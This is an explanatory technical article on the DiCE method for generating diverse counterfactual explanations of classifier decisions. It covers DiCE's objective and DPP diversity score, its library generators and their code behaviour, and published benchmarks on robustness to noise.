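# Diverse counterfactual explanations (DiCE): diversity and robustness to noisy data

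## Counterfactual explanations and the ways noise reaches them

A counterfactual explanation tells a person which changes to their data would have led a machine-learning model to a different decision about them. Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE) is a method and open-source library that produces several such explanations at once and is designed to make them differ from one another. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) introduced DiCE for decisions such as loans, university places and government aid, where the reason for a refusal does not by itself tell a person what to do about it.

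Critics say that DiCE's emphasis on diversity makes its explanations sensitive to noise (small errors and random variation in the data). Other researchers argue nearly the opposite, that showing several alternatives makes an explanation more stable. A worked example will introduce most of the terms needed to follow this debate.

### A rejected loan

The 2024 survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, gives the example of an applicant with an income of £50,000 who asks for a £10,000 loan over 35 months. The lender's model refuses the application but would have approved it with an income of £55,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's score is income in thousands of pounds, minus twice the loan amount in thousands, plus half the term in months, and that it approves applications scoring 52.5 or above. The applicant scores 50 −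 20 + 17.5 = 47.5, five points short.

A classifier is a model that sorts records into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Each possible application is a point in a space with one axis for each feature (income, amount, term). The points that score exactly 52.5 form a flat sheet called the decision boundary, with refusals on one side and approvals on the other. Neural networks and other complex classifiers have boundaries that bend and fold.

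A counterfactual is a changed version of the applicant's record to which the model gives the desired outcome. Raising income to £55,000, extending the term to 45 months, or cutting the loan to £7,500 each produces one. The procedure that finds counterfactuals is called the explainer. Explainers often search by trial and improvement, so they can propose a record that the model still rejects. A proposal is valid if the model approves it, and the validity of a set of proposals is the share that the model approves.

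Proximity is how close a counterfactual lies to the original record, and sparsity is how few features it changes. A counterfactual can be close without being sparse. For example, an income of £52,000 with a £9,000 loan over 37 months also scores 52.5, and none of its changes is large, but the applicant would have to change three things instead of one.

Plausibility is how well a counterfactual fits the data on which the lender trained the model. The toy rule would approve a loan of minus £3,000, but this counterfactual is implausible because no customer has ever requested such a loan. Diversity is how far the counterfactuals in one set differ from each other. Incomes of £55,000, £55,100 and £55,200 make a valid set with almost no diversity, while the pay rise, the longer term and the smaller loan give the applicant a real choice.

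### From one answer to several

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the search for a counterfactual its standard form. Their subject was the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. They wanted an explanation that would help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without the lender having to explain the inner workings of its model. Given a record x, a model f and a target score y′, their explainer looks for the changed record x′ that solves

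arg min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes the wrong outcome and is zero when the changed record's score equals the target. The second is the distance from the original record. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the explainer solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

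Much depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a customer's value for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies widely anyway. Say the MAD is £10,000 for income, 12 months for the term and £2,000 for the amount. The pay rise then costs 5/10 = 0.5, the longer term 10/12 = 0.83 and the smaller loan 2.5/2 = 1.25, so the formula picks the pay rise. The choice of distance has visible effects on real data too. On records of American law students, a plain squared distance led Wachter and colleagues to a counterfactual that raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. The MAD-weighted version left the grade alone and raised the entrance-exam score instead.

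An applicant on a fixed pay scale may be unable to act on a counterfactual that calls for a higher income. Wachter and colleagues concede that a single counterfactual can rest on a correct fact that the person cannot change, even when some other change would have worked, so they recommend giving several. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) adds a more general reason. To return one answer, an explainer must combine proximity, sparsity and other criteria into a single ranking, and designers rarely defend the ranking they choose. Designers generally do not know what the person needs, and a varied set helps protect against a wrong guess.

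Wachter and colleagues proposed getting several counterfactuals by running the search from different random starting points and keeping the different solutions. This fails for linear models such as the toy rule, where the formula has only one minimum, so every run ends in the same place. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) avoids this problem with integer programming, a form of exact optimisation in which some variables may take only whole-number values. The method finds the closest counterfactual, forbids the change it made, and solves again. For the loan applicant, it would return the pay rise, then the longer term, then the smaller loan. Forbidding all three leaves no solution, so the procedure drops the last prohibition, gets the smaller loan again, and stops.

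Additional counterfactuals can also expose what a model relies on. For one law student with a good predicted grade, the 2017 method reported only that a lower exam score would have changed the prediction. Russell's method reported the exam score, the grade-point average and, third, that the prediction would have dropped if the student had been black. The two methods used different classifiers, so this is more an illustration than a controlled comparison. Russell's method covers only linear models. DiCE extended the idea to any differentiable model, meaning one whose score changes smoothly enough for a search to follow its slope, by adding a term that rewards diversity to the 2017 formula.

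### Four ways for things to go wrong

All of this depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail: the record is correct, the model doesn't change, the applicant does exactly what the explanation proposes, and the explainer produces the same output when rerun on the same input.

Noise can enter through the applicant's record. Suppose a clerk types an income of £49,000 instead of £50,000. The gap grows from five points to six, and the alternatives become a term of 47 months or a loan of £7,000, while the recommended income stays at £55,000. These changes are small and proportionate because the decision boundary in this toy example is flat. Where a boundary bends, an applicant can be about equally far from two different stretches of it, and a trivial error may swap one recommendation for a quite different one. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*,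 point out that this happens even when an explainer solves the problem exactly.

Errors in the training data affect counterfactuals through the model. If the lender's files list some repaid loans as defaults (an error known as label noise), the model learns a slightly wrong boundary. If the lender then corrects the files and retrains the model, the approval threshold might move from 52.5 to 53.5, and an applicant who has meanwhile reached £55,000 would be refused again. In Christodoulou and Sun's (2026) experiments, even small losses of model accuracy, from added noise or scarce data, strongly affected the counterfactuals.

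Noise also enters when the applicant doesn't match the recommended change exactly. An income of £54,800 gives a score of 52.3, which is too low. Jiang and colleagues cite a recommended raise of £5,342.04, which nobody can negotiate to the penny. They also note that an income of £55,100 could fail where £55,000 would have passed. This can happen with a folded decision boundary, though not with the toy rule.

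Finally, the explainer itself may be random. DiCE, like the 2017 method, starts its search from random points, and on a complicated model different starts can lead to different solutions. A person may therefore get different advice on different days, even if their record and the model have not changed. In *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) count random starts among the causes of inconsistent explanations, along with the explainer's settings, such as the step size of the search or the weight λ. They also note that explainers do not keep a record of earlier explanations.

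### Stability and survival

Researchers use "robustness" for protection against all of these, and the word hides two different questions.

One question is whether the advice is stable, which here means that the set of counterfactuals changes little when the input record changes slightly. Measuring this requires a distance between two sets of counterfactuals. A common choice pairs each counterfactual with its nearest neighbour in the other set and averages the distances. The clerk's £1,000 error moves the applicant's record by 0.1 on the MAD-weighted scale and the set of three counterfactuals by about 0.21.

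Survival means that a counterfactual already issued still leads to the desired outcome if the model changes or the person doesn't follow its advice exactly.

An explainer can do well on stability and badly on whether its answers stay valid, or the reverse. An explainer that picks one of the applicant's three answers at random might propose a pay rise today and a longer term tomorrow. Its stability is poor, but the pay rise still wins approval. Russell's exact solver would return the same three answers every time, but all three sit right on the boundary, so they all fail when the threshold moves to 53.5. An income of £57,000 would still have won approval after the change, but it requires a larger raise.

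Poor survival wastes effort a person has already made, while poor stability is closer to a fairness problem. For example, Wang and colleagues describe two rejected applicants with similar finances, one of whom needs a slightly higher salary while the other needs another degree and a better job.

The survey by Jiang and colleagues sorts the research into four categories, each of which falls under one of the two questions. "Input changes" is about whether similar people receive similar counterfactuals. The other three are about whether a counterfactual stays valid: after the model's parameters are updated ("model changes"), under other models that fit the same task about equally well ("model multiplicity"), or when the person deviates slightly from it ("noisy execution").

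| What goes wrong | Category in the survey by Jiang and colleagues | Question at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the person's record | Input changes | Stability |
| Randomness in the explainer | None of its own; the limiting case of input changes, where the two inputs are identical | Stability |
| Errors in the training data | Model changes, model multiplicity | Survival |
| Inexact carrying out of the advice | Noisy execution | Survival |

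The first row needs a qualification, because an error in the record can also prevent survival. If the clerk had typed £51,000, the explainer would have proposed a term of 43 months. Once someone corrected the income, the application would score 51.5 and fail, just as it would after falling £1,000 short of a target.

Most research has focused on whether counterfactuals stay valid. Of the 35 methods in the survey's main table, 18 address model changes and only five address input changes. Later work mostly keeps these distinctions. For example, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) lists noisy execution and input changes as separate requirements. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), however, describes robust counterfactuals in terms of validity, under retraining and under uncertainty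 in the query or the algorithm. Wang and colleagues instead define robustness as similarity between sets, whether the input or the model has changed. Two papers that report "more robust" counterfactuals may therefore have measured different things.

### The disputed claim

Bakir, Goktas and Ozogur-Akyuz (2025), who propose an extended version of DiCE, write that the original "emphasizes diversity but lacks robustness", which leaves its explanations sensitive to perturbations. Wang and colleagues make a narrower criticism about stability. They point out that two people whose records differ slightly or not at all can receive different sets of diverse counterfactuals. This can happen because a complicated model has many valid counterfactuals of similar quality, and an explainer that keeps only a handful may not keep the same ones each time.

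Leofante and Potyka start from the same abundance of counterfactuals but draw the opposite conclusion, that returning several can make explanations more stable. If the nearest counterfactual changes from a pay rise to a longer loan term, an explainer that returns only the nearest one must change its answer, while one that returns both can keep returning both. Russell's work on credit data gave an early hint of this, as two very similar people received sets of counterfactuals that he called very similar on the whole. This was a single pair, with a linear model and an exact solver, so it is weak evidence about DiCE, which searches from random starting points and is not limited to linear models.

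Nobody in this exchange denies that DiCE's counterfactuals can change. The dispute is over whether more diversity makes them more sensitive to noise. This would mean that pushing the counterfactuals apart itself makes them change, and that random starts and a badly behaved search would not cause the same changes in a method that doesn't optimize for diversity.

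## How DiCE generates several counterfactuals at once

DiCE searches for all of its counterfactuals together. Mothilal and colleagues replaced the single changed record in the 2017 formula with a set of k changed records, c₁ to cₖ. Given the original record x, the model f and the desired outcome y, the explainer looks for the set that solves

arg min over c₁, …, cₖ:  (1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

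The first term penalizes counterfactuals that fall short of the desired outcome. The second is their average distance from the original record. The third is the DPP score, which measures diversity. DiCE minimizes the total, so it subtracts this score to favor more diverse sets.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between proximity and diversity. Mothilal and colleagues tried a grid of values and settled on 0.5 for proximity and 1 for diversity. They used the same pair for every record instead of tuning the weights for each person, because they thought it problematic to give people explanations produced under different settings.

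The method assumes that the model has two possible outcomes and doesn't change over time. The formula doesn't account for whether the counterfactuals still work after the model is retrained, or how similar they are to the set that a person with a slightly different record would get. Any stability is therefore a by-product of its three terms.

### The outcome penalty and the distance

For the first term, Mothilal and colleagues use a hinge loss:

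yloss = max(0, 1 − z · logit(f(c)))

Here z is 1 if the desired outcome is approval and −1 if it is refusal. The logit is the raw score that the model converts to a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which is the decision boundary, and a logit of 1 to a probability of about 0.73. For someone seeking approval, the loss is 2 at a logit of −1, falls to 1 at the boundary, and stays at zero once the logit reaches 1. A squared error like the one in the 2017 formula, with a target of 1, would keep falling until the probability reached 1, which would push the explainer towards larger changes than the person needs.

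The hinge loss gives a counterfactual a small safety margin. Suppose the toy lender's logit is the applicant's score minus 52.5. The loss then reaches zero at a score of 53.5, so the explainer would propose an income of £56,000, whereas a method that looks for the nearest approved record would propose £55,000. The extra £1,000 would be just enough to keep the application approved if the lender's threshold later rose to 53.5. The size of this margin in pounds depends on how steeply the model's score rises with income.

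The explainer reaches the margin only if moving the record that far lowers the total loss. With a proximity weight of 0.5, each unit of distance adds 0.5 to the loss, so on the validity and proximity terms alone, the move has to raise the logit by more than 0.5 per unit. If the logit rises more slowly than that, the loss is lowest when the record stays unchanged, which leaves an invalid counterfactual.

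The distance has one version for continuous features, such as income, and another for categorical features, such as occupation:

dist_cont(c, x) = (1/d_cont) Σₚ |cₚ − xₚ| / MADₚ

dist_cat(c, x) = (1/d_cat) Σₚ I(cₚ ≠ xₚ)

The first distance is the 2017 distance, averaged over the d_cont continuous features instead of summed. The second is the share of the d_cat categorical features that differ, where I is 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the categorical distance on how common each category is, but rejected the idea because a new degree is hard to get even when many people have one.

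The same objection applies to the MAD, which has no direct connection to how hard a feature is to change. InterpretML's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, a notebook from the open-source project that maintains DiCE, shows this on US census data. Weighting by the MAD makes age about seven times as hard to change as a categorical feature, and weekly working hours about three times as hard as age. The notebook acknowledges that this may sound odd, since nobody can change their age. But when both weights were set to 1, most of the counterfactuals moved age and hours to the ends of their ranges.

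### The DPP score

A determinantal point process is a probability model for choosing subsets, in which sets of similar items are unlikely. DiCE borrows the quantity at the centre of this model, the determinant of a similarity matrix, and uses it as a score. The matrix K has one row and one column for each counterfactual, with entries

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Two identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between counterfactuals increases. Every entry on the diagonal of the similarity matrix is 1, since each counterfactual is at distance 0 from itself.

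For two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²

This is 0 at d = 0, 0.75 at d = 1 and 0.94 at d = 3, so each further unit of separation adds less.

For three counterfactuals with pairwise similarities a, b and c, the determinant is

det(K) = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

If the first two counterfactuals are identical, then a = 1 and b = c, so the expression becomes 1 + 2b² − 1 − b² − b² = 0. A single duplicate therefore makes the score zero, however far away the third counterfactual is. Near-duplicates lower the score almost as much. Three counterfactuals at distances of 0.1, 3 and 3 score 0.16, while three at distances of 1, 1 and 1 score 0.5, even though the first set has about twice the average distance.

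The distances between the loan applicant's three options are averaged over the three features, using the MADs from the earlier example. The distance is 0.44 between the pay rise and the longer term, 0.58 between the pay rise and the smaller loan, and 0.69 between the longer term and the smaller loan. This set has a DPP score of 0.29. A set of three options that differ only in income, at £55,000, £55,100 and £55,200, scores about 0.00004.

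### When moving apart stops paying

The diversity term always rewards more separation, so on its own it would push counterfactuals apart forever. JuliaTrustworthyAI, which separately implements DiCE in the Julia programming language, shows this in an animation where five random points follow the slope of the DPP score alone and drift apart. In the full formula, the proximity term limits the drift.

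The paper's weights make it possible to calculate the limit for a simple case. Take k = 2, and suppose that one counterfactual is moving directly away from both the original record and its partner, so that both distances grow at the same rate. Suppose also that it is already far enough past the boundary for its hinge loss to be zero. Each further unit of distance costs λ₁/k = 0.5/2 = 0.25 in proximity. The gain in diversity is the slope of the DPP score times its weight, which is 2λ₂/(1 + d)³. With λ₂ = 1, the two are equal when

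2/(1 + d)³ = 0.25, so (1 + d)³ = 8 and d = 1

Moving the counterfactual away lowers the total until the separation d reaches 1, and then raises it. If λ₂ is 5, the condition becomes (1 + d)³ = 40, and the total keeps falling until d is about 2.4. Multiplying the diversity weight by five makes the separation about 2.4 times as large.

Near this point, changing the separation has little effect on the total. Any separation between 0.8 and 1.2 gives a total within 0.01 of the best when λ₂ = 1, as does any separation between about 2.15 and 2.7 when λ₂ = 5. A real model's decision boundary adds constraints that this example leaves out, but the arithmetic is consistent with Wang and colleagues' point that many sets can be of similar quality. A slight change to the record, or stopping the search slightly early, could produce a noticeably different set that doesn't score much worse.

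The calculation assumes that both terms use the paper's distance, which is averaged over features, so a distance of 1 means that continuous features have moved by one MAD on average. In the PyTorch version of InterpretML's current library (PyTorch is a widely used framework for neural networks), the proximity term averages the distance over all the columns of the data, but the DPP score uses the plain sum. Mothilal and colleagues' version of the census data has 29 columns once each category has its own column. For the same counterfactual, further separation would stop improving the overall objective at a summed distance of about 5.1 with λ₂ = 1 and about 9.5 with λ₂ = 5. Changing one category adds 2 to this distance, because one column falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. With the paper's default weights, further separation therefore stops helping after two or three category changes.

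The effect of a given weight also depends on the size of the set. Ten counterfactuals, each at a distance of 1 from all the others, have a DPP score of only 0.01. In the paper's units, moving one of them away from the other nine would increase the diversity term by about 0.009 per unit of distance and the proximity penalty by 0.05. At k = 2 and the same spacing, the two increases were equal. A diversity weight that suits a pair of counterfactuals may therefore have much less effect in a larger set.

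### The search, step by step

Mothilal and colleagues first scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, then start each of the k counterfactuals at a random point, which causes the random variation between runs described earlier. InterpretML has since changed the default in the library's gradient-based code. The first counterfactual now starts at the original record, the second starts 0.01 above it on every feature that the user allows to vary, the third 0.02 above, and so on. The offsets are needed because two counterfactuals that started at the same point would move identically at every step and never separate. With this default, the PyTorch version makes no random choices that affect the outcome, so rerunning it on the same record and model should give the same set. Users can still ask for random starts.

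The explainer uses gradient descent. At each step, it computes the slope of the whole formula and moves all k counterfactuals slightly in the direction that lowers the formula's value. This joint movement distinguishes DiCE from running a single-counterfactual search k times. The DPP score depends on every pair, so the best position for each counterfactual depends on where the others are. If an error in the record shifts one of them, the diversity term can shift the rest. This is one way that pursuing diversity could amplify noise, though the size of the effect can't be determined from the formula alone.

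The search runs for at most 5,000 steps, stopping earlier if the total has settled and the counterfactuals are valid. Because the formula can have many local minima, the search may also run out of steps and end without a valid set. InterpretML's code therefore keeps a backup during the search: the fully valid set whose predicted probabilities were on average nearest to the approval threshold. If the final set contains an invalid counterfactual, the code returns the backup. The backup's counterfactuals are valid but less likely to survive, because they clear the threshold by only a small margin.

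Gradient descent requires values that change smoothly, but a categorical feature such as occupation can't be halfway between "sales" and "service". DiCE therefore gives every category its own column (one-hot encoding) and lets each column take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. An extra penalty encourages the columns for each feature to add up to 1. At the end, DiCE picks the category with the highest value.

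This last rounding step can turn a tiny numerical difference into a different category. If the search ends with 0.51 for "sales" and 0.49 for "service", the person's counterfactual has a sales job. A slightly different record might reverse the two numbers and therefore the advice. Rounding can also move a counterfactual back across the decision boundary, so the library tests whether the rounded version is valid before it stops.

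**User constraints.** A user can list the features that may change or set a range for each one, such as a maximum income of 200,000. The PyTorch code keeps features the user has ruled out at their original values. After every step, it moves any value outside its range back to the nearest limit.

DiCE handles **sparsity**, which means changing few features, after the search. The formula leaves it out because a count of changed features gives gradient descent no slope to follow. DiCE moves continuous features that have changed only slightly back towards their original values for as long as the model's prediction is still the desired one. A change counts as slight if it is smaller than both the feature's MAD and the tenth percentile of the feature's deviations from the median in the training data.

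Making a counterfactual sparser can remove the margin that the hinge loss provided. Suppose the search gives the loan applicant an income of £51,000 and a term of 45 months, for a score of 51 − 20 + 22.5 = 53.5. If the £1,000 rise counts as a slight change and the ten extra months do not, DiCE moves the income back to £50,000. The applicant then has to change only the term, but the score drops to 52.5, which the lender still approves with no margin left.

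**Causal filtering.** The search treats features as independent, so it can recommend a doctorate without the years needed to earn one. Mothilal and colleagues propose a filter that runs after the search and discards any counterfactual that breaks causal rules supplied by the user. They tried two rules on the census data: more education requires a higher age, and education can't decrease. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education broke a rule.

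Filtering afterwards is simple but wasteful. The person may receive fewer than k counterfactuals, and the search will have positioned the rest partly to keep them away from the ones removed. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that building the rules into the search would be more efficient, but left this for future work.

### Generators that need no gradients

Many lenders use models such as decision forests, which combine large numbers of yes-or-no rules and have no slope for a search to follow. InterpretML's *Releases* lists the addition of random, genetic and k-d tree generators to the DiCE library for such models. The library uses the random generator by default.

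The random generator makes 1,000 copies of the person's record, changes one randomly chosen feature in each to a random value from the permitted range, and keeps the copies that get the desired outcome. It then makes another random change to every copy and checks again. After at least two rounds, it stops once it has k valid counterfactuals. If it has more than k, it picks k at random. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random* shows that no step measures how far the counterfactuals are from the person's record or from each other.

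The results can be far from diverse. An official InterpretML tutorial, *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, uses the generator to find four changes that would lead a model to predict that a 27-year-old man earns over $50,000. With one random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices), the output labelled "diverse counterfactual set" gave him an associate degree all four times and changed his age to 87, 67, 61 and 72.

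Repeated runs of DiCE can return different sets of counterfactuals for the same record because the current source code has no default seed, although a comment in the tutorial gives the default as 17. Setting a seed usually fixes this. However, the code uses two random number generators and seeds one of them only when it samples a continuous feature. If every feature that can vary is categorical, the same seed can still produce different counterfactuals.

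To find k counterfactuals, the genetic generator improves a population of candidates over several generations. It starts with 10k candidates (40 when k is 4), which by default it takes from the training records that have the desired predicted outcome and are nearest to the person. In each generation it keeps the k best candidates and replaces the rest with new ones, each combining two existing candidates. Each feature of a new candidate has a 40% chance of coming from the first parent, a 40% chance of coming from the second, and a 20% chance of mutating. The process runs for up to 500 generations and ends early when the best score stops improving and the k best candidates are valid.

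The library's documentation and code differ on whether the genetic generator optimizes for diversity. InterpretML's official reference page, *dice_ml.explainer_interfaces package*, lists it among the generators that use the diversity weight, with a default of 5. But the code in InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_genetic* stores this weight and never uses it. The function that scores candidates adds up only the outcome penalty, proximity and sparsity, weighting proximity and sparsity at 0.2 each. It scores each candidate separately, and the generator returns the k best even if they resemble each other, as long as they aren't identical.

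Mutation is meant to maintain diversity, according to a comment in the code, but it adds less variety than this suggests. For a categorical feature, it picks a random category. For a continuous feature, the code draws a random number between the feature's minimum and that same minimum, so every mutation gives the lowest possible value. New ages and incomes must therefore come mostly from the starting candidates.

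The generator has no seed setting, so to repeat a run exactly, a user has to seed both Python's `random` module and NumPy before calling the generator.

The k-d tree generator selects counterfactuals from the training data instead of creating new records. A k-d tree is a data structure for quickly finding the nearest points in a dataset. InterpretML's code runs the model on the training data, builds a tree from the records that have the desired prediction, and looks up the ones nearest to the person. The aim is to offer only combinations of features that real people have had, but there may be too few matching records. When the tutorial limited which features could vary, a request for four counterfactuals for the same 27-year-old returned one, and limits on age and working hours left none.

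A lookup is not random, so the same record, model and data give the same set. However, the tree is sensitive to units. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base*, which contains the code all the generators share, builds the tree from unscaled values, without dividing them by the MAD. In a loan dataset with incomes in pounds, a £10 difference in income would add more to the distance than a different occupation. Errors in the training records can also reach the applicant directly, because this generator returns those records as advice.

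For the 27-year-old, the k-d tree and genetic generators had three of their four counterfactuals in common, which is unsurprising because the genetic search starts from the tree's results. All of the counterfactuals from both generators required him to get married.

| Generator | Main defaults | Random choices | Uses the DPP score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (PyTorch) | Weights of 0.5 for proximity and 1 for diversity; 500 to 5,000 steps | None with the default start | Yes |
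| Random | 1,000 samples | Yes; seed available but not set | No |
| Genetic | Population of 10k; up to 500 generations; weights of 0.2 for proximity and sparsity | Yes; no seed setting | No |
| K-d tree | Nearest training records with the desired prediction | None | No |

Even with the gradient generator, changing the diversity weight may have no effect. The function that users call accepts weights for proximity, sparsity and diversity, but the current shared code, in InterpretML's *explainer_base.py*, doesn't pass them to the generator. Someone who sets the diversity weight to 5 for a PyTorch model still gets the generator's default of 1, with no warning. In an older version of the file, the function did pass these settings to the generator. The versions for TensorFlow, another neural-network framework, have their own function that accepts the weights.

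If an experiment that reports results for "DiCE" used the random, genetic or k-d tree generator, its results can't show whether rewarding diversity through the DPP score makes explanations sensitive to noise, because those generators don't use that reward in their search. An experiment that varied the diversity weight through the current PyTorch interface would have compared identical settings.

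## Benchmarks of DiCE on clean data

Mothilal and colleagues introduced DiCE in a 2020 paper and tested it on four public datasets. Adult-Income comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. LendingClub and German-Credit contain loan records, with repayment and credit risk as the outcomes. COMPAS contains records of US bail applicants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. COMPAS has only five features, one of them continuous.

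For each dataset, Mothilal and colleagues trained a linear model and a small neural network, which classified 66% to 82% of unseen records correctly. They then used each explainer to generate between one and ten counterfactuals for each of 500 random test records.

On the neural networks, the benchmarks compared DiCE with three baselines: the 2017 method, which returns one counterfactual; the same search run from several random starting points; and DiCE's own joint search with the diversity weight set to zero. The last comparison is the most informative because only the diversity term differs. On the linear models, the baseline was Russell's integer-programming method.

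DiCE's validity was close to 100% for every set size on all four datasets. This figure counts only distinct counterfactuals, so duplicates lower it even when they are valid. The competing methods did produce duplicates, and on COMPAS none of them found more than six distinct valid counterfactuals for any person. On LendingClub, however, the method using random starts also reached about 100%.

Mothilal and colleagues measured diversity as the mean distance between pairs of counterfactuals. They avoided the DPP score, which DiCE optimizes directly. On the continuous features of LendingClub, DiCE's sets of ten counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse as those of competing methods. On the categorical features of LendingClub and Adult-Income, the competing methods' diversity stayed near zero.

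DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original record than those of the methods without a diversity reward. Mothilal and colleagues call this trade-off between diversity and proximity inherent. For categorical features, DiCE's proximity was at most about 30% lower than its competitors'. Resetting small changes in continuous features to their original values made the counterfactuals somewhat closer to the record, but they then differed from each other in fewer features.

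With linear models, however, DiCE's sets were more diverse than Russell's on every dataset, and on Adult-Income and LendingClub they were also closer to the original record and changed fewer features. A less diverse set is therefore not necessarily closer, since closeness also depends heavily on how each method searches. These results are averages over only the records for which Russell's method found the full number of counterfactuals.

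### Guessing the boundary from a few examples

Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether a set of counterfactuals helps someone understand the model. They replaced human subjects with a nearest-neighbour classifier trained only on the original record and its counterfactuals. The classifier assigns each new record the outcome of the closest of these. They evaluated it on 1,000 random points around each original record, at distances of up to 0.5, 1 or 2 MADs.

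The benchmark was LIME, which approximates a model near one record with a linear formula, here fitted to 5,000 samples. The comparison used the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the records with the desired outcome and raises few false alarms. On Adult-Income, with four counterfactuals and the smallest radius, DiCE's nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.44 and LIME scored 0.19. DiCE also led in most other settings, but it scored lower than LIME on LendingClub with ten counterfactuals and the smallest radius.

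These results are weak evidence for diversity, because counterfactuals from random starts and from the version with zero diversity weight did about as well as DiCE's on every dataset except LendingClub. The scores also rose quickly with the first few examples, so Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two counterfactuals may be enough for this classifier.

The test also favors distant counterfactuals. If the loan applicant earns £50,000 and the counterfactual is £55,000, a nearest-neighbour classifier puts the boundary halfway between them, at £52,500, but the true boundary is £55,000. A counterfactual of £60,000 would put the boundary in the right place, although it is worse advice because the applicant needs only £55,000.

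### Advice that nobody could follow

Nearly 80% of DiCE's counterfactuals for Adult-Income changed the person's education. More than a third of these were infeasible because they broke a rule about age or degrees, so at least about a quarter of all the counterfactuals were infeasible. Among people with a master's, doctorate or professional degree, almost half of the education changes were infeasible.

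One of the paper's examples is a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job. In one counterfactual for earning over $50,000, she has finished professional school, is married and works 57 hours a week, but is still 22. In another, she is a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues expect users to lock features such as sex, but left such features free in this example.

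In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) checked DiCE against many more rules. The rules are denial constraints, which valid records must obey, such as "nobody under 17 holds a doctorate". Some compare two records. For example, if one New York condo has more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another, it can't have less floor space. Asael and colleagues extracted most of their rules automatically from the data and wrote a few by hand.

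Asael and colleagues asked DiCE for five counterfactuals for each of ten records per dataset and repeated this ten times. Every counterfactual broke at least one rule on Adult and on a synthetic tax dataset, as did 97.1% on New York housing and 55.9% on a larger census dataset. These percentages depend on the choice of rules. For the larger census dataset, they sampled 200 of the 2,566 rules their software found.

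Diversity does not explain all of this. Asael and colleagues also ran four explainers without DiCE's diversity term, including two that learn what realistic records look like. On Adult, every counterfactual they could check from these methods also broke a rule. They did not run DiCE with the diversity weight set to zero, which would have isolated the effect of the DPP score.

### Later comparisons with other explainers

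Three other studies compare DiCE with newer methods, and two of them use generators that ignore the DPP score.

Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, compared DiCE's random, genetic and k-d tree generators with Alibi-CFRL, which learns to produce counterfactuals by reinforcement learning. Each explainer returned five counterfactuals per record for a model built from decision trees. A record counted as a success if at least one of the five was valid, a much looser standard than requiring the whole set to be valid. All three DiCE generators succeeded on 76% of the Adult records, and Alibi-CFRL succeeded on 96.5%. All four succeeded on every German Credit record.

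On German Credit, which has 20 features, the random generator changed an average of 1.8 features, compared with 11.9 for the genetic generator and 12.2 for the k-d tree, which the genetic search uses as its starting point.

Yuan and colleagues' distance measurements also look wrong. The k-d tree generator returns training records, so its counterfactuals should be at or near distance zero from the training data. They report average distances of 8.000 on Adult and 13.000 on German Credit, exactly the numbers of categorical features in the two datasets. Perhaps the calculation treated every category as a mismatch. They base their conclusion that the random generator stays closest to the data on this measurement. Despite the study's subject, they report no diversity score.

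Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025), in *DiCoFlex*, compared the gradient version of DiCE with a generative model that learns from each training record's nearest neighbours in the other class. They generated up to 100 counterfactuals per record with each method and kept ten valid ones at random. DiCE's were much further from the original record on continuous features:

| Dataset | Distance, DiCE | Distance, DiCoFlex | Diversity, DiCE | Diversity, DiCoFlex |
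|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.10 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 2.04 |
| Bank marketing | 7.12 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 3.81 |
| Credit card default | 1.04 | 0.46 | 51.2 | 62.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 3.48 | 0.69 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The diversity columns show the logarithm of the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs a set of counterfactuals covers. By these figures, DiCE did worse on both proximity and diversity. However, it changed fewer categorical features on three of the four datasets. The difference was clear on bank marketing (11% against 50%) and credit card default (26% against 42%), but negligible on Give Me Some Credit.

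The sampling procedure may have put DiCE at a disadvantage. DiCE spreads out a whole set, so ten counterfactuals drawn at random from a larger set may be less spread out than ten chosen together. If DiCE searched for all 100 at once, the diversity reward would also have had almost no effect, because 100 counterfactuals at a distance of 1 from each other have a DPP score of about 10⁻²⁸.

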